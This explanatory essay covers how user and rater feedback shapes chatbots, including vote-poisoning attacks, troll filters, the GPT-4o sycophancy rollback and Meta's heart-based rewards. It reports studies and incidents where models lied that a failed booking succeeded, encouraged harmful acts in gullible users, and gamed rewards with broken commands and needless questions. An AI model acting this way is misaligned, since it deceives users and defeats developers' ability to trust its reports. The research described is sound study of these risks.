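Developers who use the same training method with different raters can end up with different chatbots. They can pay people to compare answers, count users' thumbs up and down, or search users' ordinary messages for approval ("perfect, thanks") and complaints.

### Paid raters

Companies usually know more about their paid raters than about the users who click, but the paid raters may be very few. Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used in their test, contains comparisons by only 115 people, who averaged about 1,470 each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that count and describes a larger dataset, Community Alignment, collected from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*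 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes its forerunner, which recruited people born in 75 countries.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

Instructions to raters can also influence ratings. Kirk and colleagues did not define a good answer for their raters because they wanted people's own opinions. If a company does define one, the ratings will partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the definition, as with XiaoIce's ranker.

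### Users who click

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online for American adults in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to improve the chatbot with data from its users, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 of the resulting conversations. About 31% of users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once, but they rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages.

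Xu and colleagues then showed samples of these messages to crowdworkers, three for each message, and took the majority's verdict.

| What the user had clicked | Crowdworkers called the message good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| Nothing | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

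A thumbs up added little information, since crowdworkers liked most of the unrated messages too. A thumbs down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of nearly half the messages that users had called inappropriate. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily right, because users knew what they had wanted from the conversation.

The clicks also understated the bot's quality. Users clicked thumbs up and thumbs down about equally often, although crowdworkers rated 83% of the bot's messages good. If every click had agreed with the crowdworkers, a bad message would have been nearly five times as likely to get a click as a good one.

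*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a larger gap in a commercial system, where only 34% of ratings were positive but an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. If both numbers are right, dissatisfied users were nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. In simulations, the average rating differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough figures for how often people click thumbs up and how much more often they click thumbs down. Without those figures, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points.

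Nobody can tell from the clicks alone whether the 31% of BlenderBot's users who clicked were younger, angrier or more religious than the 69% who didn't. A company could ask users about themselves, but those who answered would be another self-selected group.

### Approval in ordinary messages

Far more people react to an answer in words than click a button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people test and compare models, and WildChat, from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, often just a rewording of the request.

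Finding this feedback automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

Praise is also a doubtful guide to good behaviour. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many users were trying to jailbreak the model and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so some users were presumably just grateful for a good answer to a difficult question. A program that counts "great job" as a reward will reinforce compliance with improper requests as well as good answers.

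Liu and colleagues trained two small models to give more answers like those users had praised and fewer like those they had complained about. With the LMSYS data, one model's score on a test of short questions stayed at 6.09, while its score on a harder test fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The other model improved slightly on both. They also had a stronger model rewrite the bad answers, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint usually helped on the short questions but lowered scores on the harder ones. The harder questions had clear instructions, and the researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

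Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the tests instead. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of cases in which the model fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it to the other revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

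This is a good reason to distrust AI judges, but the evidence that the complaints helped also relies on one. Another AI judge, which had read the complaint, decided whether a revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 1 is complete agreement).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed complaints that reflected only one user's taste, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used an AI model to identify the complaints that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and kept only those, which were 47.9% of the total. But if enough vegans complain, a model might usefully learn to ask about diet first, and it can't learn that from complaints the filter has discarded.

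### Differences between countries and groups

PRISM's 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models and rated their answers, and the models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

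They also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, Americans overall were slightly more satisfied on average than when a representative 100 chose, but people who weren't white were less satisfied. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when shown beside three others.

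Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, in samples that matched each national population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers. The researchers had written or selected three of the answers to reflect different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal expression versus economic and physical security. For "I'm struggling with a loss", one answer might mention the support of faith and another the healing effect of time.

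People varied widely within every country, while the English answers from all 21 language models were almost entirely secular and focused on personal expression. The models' range covered only 41% of the people's scores. Scores clustered around the middle, so the other 59% did not necessarily want conservative chatbots. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from a Llama model. People happy with current chatbots would presumably choose that answer often, so the 41% may be too low.

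Hiring more varied raters doesn't help if the answers they choose between are too similar. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. When the researchers asked it for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method for Community Alignment. Without it, a religious rater in Brazil might have to choose between four secular answers, and the reward model would learn only which one she disliked least.

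Differences between groups also affect what a model learns. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on the ratings of women, liberals or white people then scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on these qualities than models trained on the ratings of men, conservatives or Black people.

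But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity was only 0.38 out of 1 among women and also among men. A panel with equal numbers of men and women is fairer than an unbalanced one, but one woman's ratings still don't predict another's well.

Two larger sets of votes also suggest that preferences differ between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, grouped by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that groups of voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing models, often make opposite choices from the same pair.

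There is also evidence that raters' backgrounds can make little difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly American and British, chose the better of two actions in everyday situations. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to favour actions that showed a particular trait. Background evidently matters more for some questions than for others, and a developer can find out which only by recording it.

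### Steering a model with votes

A group's taste can shape a model without anyone intending it. A single user can also try to shape one on purpose, which is a form of poisoning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what someone could achieve using only messages to a chatbot and votes on its answers. Unlike Tay's "repeat after me" command, these votes have no effect until the company next trains on them, but then they can affect what the model tells everyone.

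The researchers simulated the votes and trained small open models with about seven billion parameters. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback. One attack aimed to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only that score would have missed the attack.

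Ordinary votes did little to weaken the effect of the attacker's. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the malicious votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and don't counteract that shift.

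The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Its answers to open-ended questions about the invented animal or the false news did not change, even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was computer code, where 200 malicious examples were enough to make the model use an insecure shortcut in 60% of its solutions. The model could presumably produce the shortcut already, and strengthening an existing tendency is easier than adding a new claim, as one would expect if training multiplies the probabilities a model starts with.

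These results show that having many honest voters is not a sufficient defence, but they don't show that one person could do the same to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues could not test companies' safeguards, and a company could limit how many votes it uses from each account. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method, though they describe it as comparable.

The attacker's 200 votes are also few compared with the 1,470 comparisons that Anthropic's average paid rater contributed. Those raters had far less power over any one subject because their comparisons covered many, and a company can also check paid work. Still, a handful of raters who shared an unusual opinion on a subject could unintentionally shift a model's answers about it.

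### Finding trolls among the helpers

Meta's researchers expected some of BlenderBot's users to mislead it. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into helpers and trolls and looked for ways to learn only from the helpers.

The researchers' filters train a model on part of the labelled data and use it to predict the labels in the rest. A simple filter removes each label that differs from the prediction. Their best one also counts how often each user's labels differ and removes everything from users whose labels differ too often, on the theory that trolls mislabel repeatedly.

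Researchers tested the filters on about 200 messages that users had supposedly labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were simulated trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls sent only messages that were offensive but contained no obvious bad language, and labelled them all safe. The table gives the error rate of a program trained on the data that remained after filtering.

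| Labels used for training | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users and labels removed | 12% | 28% |
| Every false label removed | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record worked well against ordinary trolls, although nearly half the labels this filter removed were correct. Both filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls. The researchers think this is partly because everyone who submitted politely worded contempt labelled it safe, so the data contained no correctly labelled examples from which a program could learn that such messages are offensive.

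In the real BlenderBot data, abusive users were less of a threat to the ratings than their language suggested. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations as adversarial because they contained enough flagged messages. The bot's messages in those conversations got thumbs up less often than its messages elsewhere, and crowdworkers agreed with 81% of those thumbs, compared with 92% in other conversations. Many people who were abusive to the bot apparently still rated it honestly, so ignoring their votes because of their language would lose mostly good information.

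Filtering users raised the accuracy of BlenderBot's reward model only slightly, from 80.7% to 82%. A model trained on about a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. But this test favoured the crowdworkers, because it measured accuracy as agreement with other crowdworkers. It also included only messages on which all three of them agreed, so it could not show how the filter affected votes on messages that people sincerely disagree about.

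### When a filter removes a sincere minority

A filter that removes people for disagreeing can't distinguish a troll from someone with an unusual but sincere opinion. Suppose 90% of users prefer secular answers about grief and the rest prefer religious ones. A religious user who asks about grief in one of every ten conversations will seldom look suspicious, but a religious widow who talks to the chatbot mostly about her loss will disagree with the model most of the time. The filter may delete all her votes, including those on unrelated topics such as recipes.

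This problem is worse when each user has given few ratings. Suppose a filter removes anyone who disagrees with the model on more than half of their ratings, and that typical users disagree 15% of the time and members of a minority 40%. With ten ratings each, roughly the average in Ju and colleagues' test, the filter would remove about one typical user in 700 but one minority member in six. With 100 ratings each, it would remove fewer than 2% of the minority. More ratings would not keep the widow in the data, though, because her true rate of disagreement is above the limit.

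A fairer filter would test people on questions that sincere users of all groups answer alike, such as whether a string of random letters is a good reply. This would catch a troll who reverses every label without excluding the widow. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests with their paid raters for a similar purpose. A filter could also check whether each rater's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a rater's inconsistency as a sign that a stated preference may not be real. By that standard, the widow's votes would count because she gives the same answer each time.

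An attacker could pass both tests by answering the easy questions honestly and always lying about one subject. Limiting how many votes each person can cast on a subject is a better defence because it doesn't require guessing who is sincere. The limit would slow down one person who casts hundreds of votes and leave the widow most of her influence, though an attacker with many accounts could still get around it.

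A majority vote can still discard a minority's ratings after they pass the filter. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings.

Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. I think some sincere opinions shouldn't influence a chatbot, but a company should set those limits openly, by deciding what its chatbot may say. A filter that removes users who disagree too often with everyone else could remove a lesbian user along with someone who despises her.

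### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode resembled Tay's, but xAI's explanation doesn't involve ratings or training.

xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted posts by X users (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The company also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

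The update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. That fits PolitiFact's timeline, in which Grok disowned its earlier posts at around that time. Grok blamed "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's account, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of why it went wrong. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He put more of the blame on the people writing to Grok, while xAI blamed the instructions and the posts Grok was reading. Both explanations could be true, since a user can write to Grok in the middle of an extremist thread.

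Outsiders can't check this explanation, but it is much more specific than anything Microsoft said about Tay. If it is right, the extremist posts influenced Grok only while it was reading them. In that case, no filter for dishonest raters would have helped, because nobody had rated anything. The people who wrote the posts may not have been thinking of Grok. xAI had chosen to let a chatbot read them and had told it how to respond.

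The repair was different too. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI removed the old code and froze Grok's public account, though people could still talk to it privately. A company that had trained its model on malicious votes would have to find those votes and retrain the model.

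## What happened when language models were trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days, a problem that arose without trolls or extremist posts.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took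 about 24 hours.

On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May said the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the shift larger. It didn't report testing the update without the ratings reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

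OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, according to its statement of 29 April. The update apparently changed how much they counted, and a modest change in weight can be enough to make a model favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. The candid answer leads by 0.4 points if the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they make up 40%. Under the formula for RLHF with β = 0.2, a model that initially chose each answer half the time would flatter 12% of the time at the 20% weight and 73% at the 40% weight.

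OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But it judged this partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the model, so a model that had learned to win good ratings by flattery would do well. The automated tests also looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

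The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. It did not give up on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, noting that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta published a much more detailed account of training on approval. Users of its chatbot can press on a message and add a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how likely a message was to get a heart, using a million conversations, a tenth of them with hearts. The model's predictions for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tried those versions on users.

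The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of messages a new user gave hearts to on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like a chatbot may give it more hearts, so this doesn't show that a chatbot can make people loyal by collecting them.

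Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. The training rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, using scores Meta had derived from expert annotators' judgements, but gave a different weight to predicted hearts in each. Each version answered at least a million real messages.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
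| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain in hearts is statistically solid, but it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million messages. Users still gave no heart to more than 99.8% of the answers, so the count is weak evidence of whether most answers were any better. The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain and could be anything from under 1% to almost 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where the chatbot's more cheerful tone presumably mattered most.

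Han and colleagues report a 16% fall in helpfulness for the version that gave hearts the most weight. The percentage means little, because only differences between reward scores matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that they increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

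Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye at the wrong time. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When one user greeted the model, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which XiaoIce's CPS would have penalised along with the goodbyes.

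The reward model also penalized justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving the chatbot's tone.

### Answers that nobody in the crowd wrote

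When Iruda called lesbians disgusting, it was repeating a word somebody had written in a private message, which Scatter Lab could in principle have found and deleted. Meta's chatbot answered greetings with farewells, although nobody had written that it should. Users had given hearts to sensible goodbyes at the end of pleasant conversations. The reward model learned what those messages had in common, and training then produced more messages with the same features, including some that made no sense in context.

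Filters built for imitation would not have helped, because "Have a wonderful day!" contains no slurs or addresses. Looking for dishonest users would not have helped either, since the people who gave the hearts were honest and probably meant something like "thanks, that was nice". If Meta had banned the word "bye", it would still have rewarded other phrases that resemble a warm farewell. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded when the user was really leaving.

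Unlike a bot that copies people's replies at random, one trained on user approval can become more flattering than anyone in its data, as long as each extra compliment earns a slightly higher score.

### A simulation with a gullible minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already used simulated users to study how training on approval could do much more harm than a warm farewell at the wrong moment. They started with a small Meta model that had been through safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model towards the answers with good ratings, and repeated this cycle several times.

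In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see whether the booking had gone through. Within a few training cycles, the model was telling them the booking had succeeded. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In the most important experiment, users wanted a therapist's encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The researchers made most of these users independent and averse to such encouragement, and made the rest gullible and likely to reward it. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice.

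The other 98% of users could protect them only if the model had to treat everyone alike. Suppose there are 1,000 users, 20 of them gullible, and each awards one point for the kind of answer they like and takes one away for the other kind. Giving everybody sound advice earns 960 points, and giving everybody harmful encouragement earns minus 960. A model that can recognise the 20 gullible users can earn all 1,000 points by giving each group the answers it likes. The developer would see the share of satisfied users rise from 98% to 100%, which looks like a small improvement.

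Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect any change. When 2% of the users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's test scores, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved.

Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though not everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users are much less likely to notice this than to notice that their ticket doesn't exist.

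Since Williams and colleagues decided in advance what each simulated user would reward, the experiment can't show how many real people would approve of harmful advice. It shows that if a few did, and the model could recognise them, other users' feedback would not protect them. There is some evidence that real users' votes can favour harmful responses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, for conversations that might weaken people's control over their own beliefs or actions in ways they would regret. Such conversations were fairly rare, but a higher than average share of them had a thumbs up. Users may have been rewarding something bad for them, or they may have sincerely wanted someone else to decide.

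### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

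These comparisons have limits. For general requests for advice, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. The Reddit verdicts are themselves a crowd's opinions, though that crowd has no stake in the dispute.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table gives the difference between those who got support and those who got criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

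| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor telling people that an AI had written the answer made a significant difference to these results. People rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They often described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair", apparently without noticing that it would have supported them anyway.

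The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism. In the live chat, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done (Cheng and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same paper). Some of the difference may therefore come from people who felt worse after the critical chatbot criticised them, some of whom were presumably in the right and had no reason to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that support can mislead, because outsiders had judged them beforehand.

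Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict, or reduce their willingness to see that person's side, compared with a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

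Ibrahim and colleagues found other effects in a longer study, in which 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a chatbot every other day or, in a control group, using none. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain some of the difference in satisfaction.

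In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Most of them (54.6%) preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. As with the 70/30 vote on the poem, strong training on these choices could give almost everybody the sycophantic chatbot, including the 45% who preferred another one.

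A different group of 228 people had told the researchers that when they asked for advice, they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from people close to them than from an AI. If the 500 were similar, many of them chose a chatbot for something they would not have asked of it beforehand. It isn't obvious whether what people say beforehand or what they later choose is closer to their values. Someone can discover by trying a chatbot that they like being understood by it, but people can also enjoy a third drink that they had decided not to have.

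### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Records of raters' choices give less reason to blame them for sycophancy than the findings above do. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how far each answer in three large datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The datasets were Anthropic's, Community Alignment, and a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models.

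| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference | Difference when a moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable, because the user was right. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that the grader considered wrong. Its voters are ordinary users comparing answers to their own messages, and they may believe the claims they make. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the result.

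Earlier research, which *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises, had found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of raters' choices in Anthropic's data. Both findings can be true, since even the best predictor may not predict much. Training can also amplify a weak preference. When one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair agreed with the user more than the other did, voters chose it about 59% of the time. In the two-answer example with β = 0.2, a model trained on that preference would choose the more agreeable answer 86% of the time. Whether this does any harm depends on how often the user is wrong.

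Sycophancy can also have causes other than user votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without training them further. When they put a description of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points. They also trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. Inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when the instructions downplayed them. A company that stopped training on user votes could therefore still produce a sycophantic chatbot by asking for one that is supportive and remembers its users.

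### What users know and raters miss

Companies also have good reasons to keep listening to users. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators apply guidelines written by researchers and may not care about the same things as users. Users also find out things that annotators can't learn from reading an answer, such as whether a clearly written recipe actually worked.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to rely on an unreliable AI judge when they tested complaints from real conversations, but they also ran a cleaner experiment. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests. In one answer, it changed a database command to delete every account instead of only inactive ones. That model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The smaller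 model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. The judge that decided whether each error was fixed agreed well with human checkers this time (0.81 out of 1).

The complaints came from the same model that had planted the errors, so they were better informed than most users' complaints would be. Even so, the experiment shows how much a reader can miss. In cases where only the larger model's revision with the complaint had removed the error, a strong AI judge that saw both revisions, but not the complaint, preferred the correct one just 54.6% of the time. Someone who had run the command and lost every account could easily have told which revision was correct.

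*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on what users wrote in their own conversations, including corrections, improved models on reasoning as well as other tasks. Ratings of single messages can also be useful, even though reward models usually learn from two answers to the same request and a user who clicks a heart has seen only one. When Han and colleagues split up the pairs in Anthropic's data to imitate such ratings, the reward model's accuracy fell by only about 3%.

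### What companies described in 2026

Meta continued to train chatbots on how people used them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company trained reward models to estimate how engaging an answer would be and used them to improve the next generation. It deployed eight new models between July 2024 and April 2025 and compared each with a baseline for seven days. Seven of the eight models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. People chatted more, but a test that measures engagement would also count growing reliance on a chatbot as success.

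Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also worked at Meta, recommended more caution with preference data. Before training, they would identify the kinds of conversation in which the user is wrong and rebalance the data so that it does not reward agreeing with the user in them. They also suggested collecting ratings from more representative groups of people, as Community Alignment did.

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, relied on a different kind of approval. In March 2026 it described turning users' interactions with Composer, its coding model, into rewards for training and producing a new version about every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the model's changes to their code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Programmers can run the code before deciding whether to keep it, so their decisions depend less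 than a heart reaction does on how pleasant the answer sounds.

Composer also learned to exploit these rewards. It sent broken commands to its own tools, which let it avoid bad scores, and it put off changing the code by asking unnecessary questions. Users could only reject changes the model had made, so it could avoid a bad score on a difficult task by making none.
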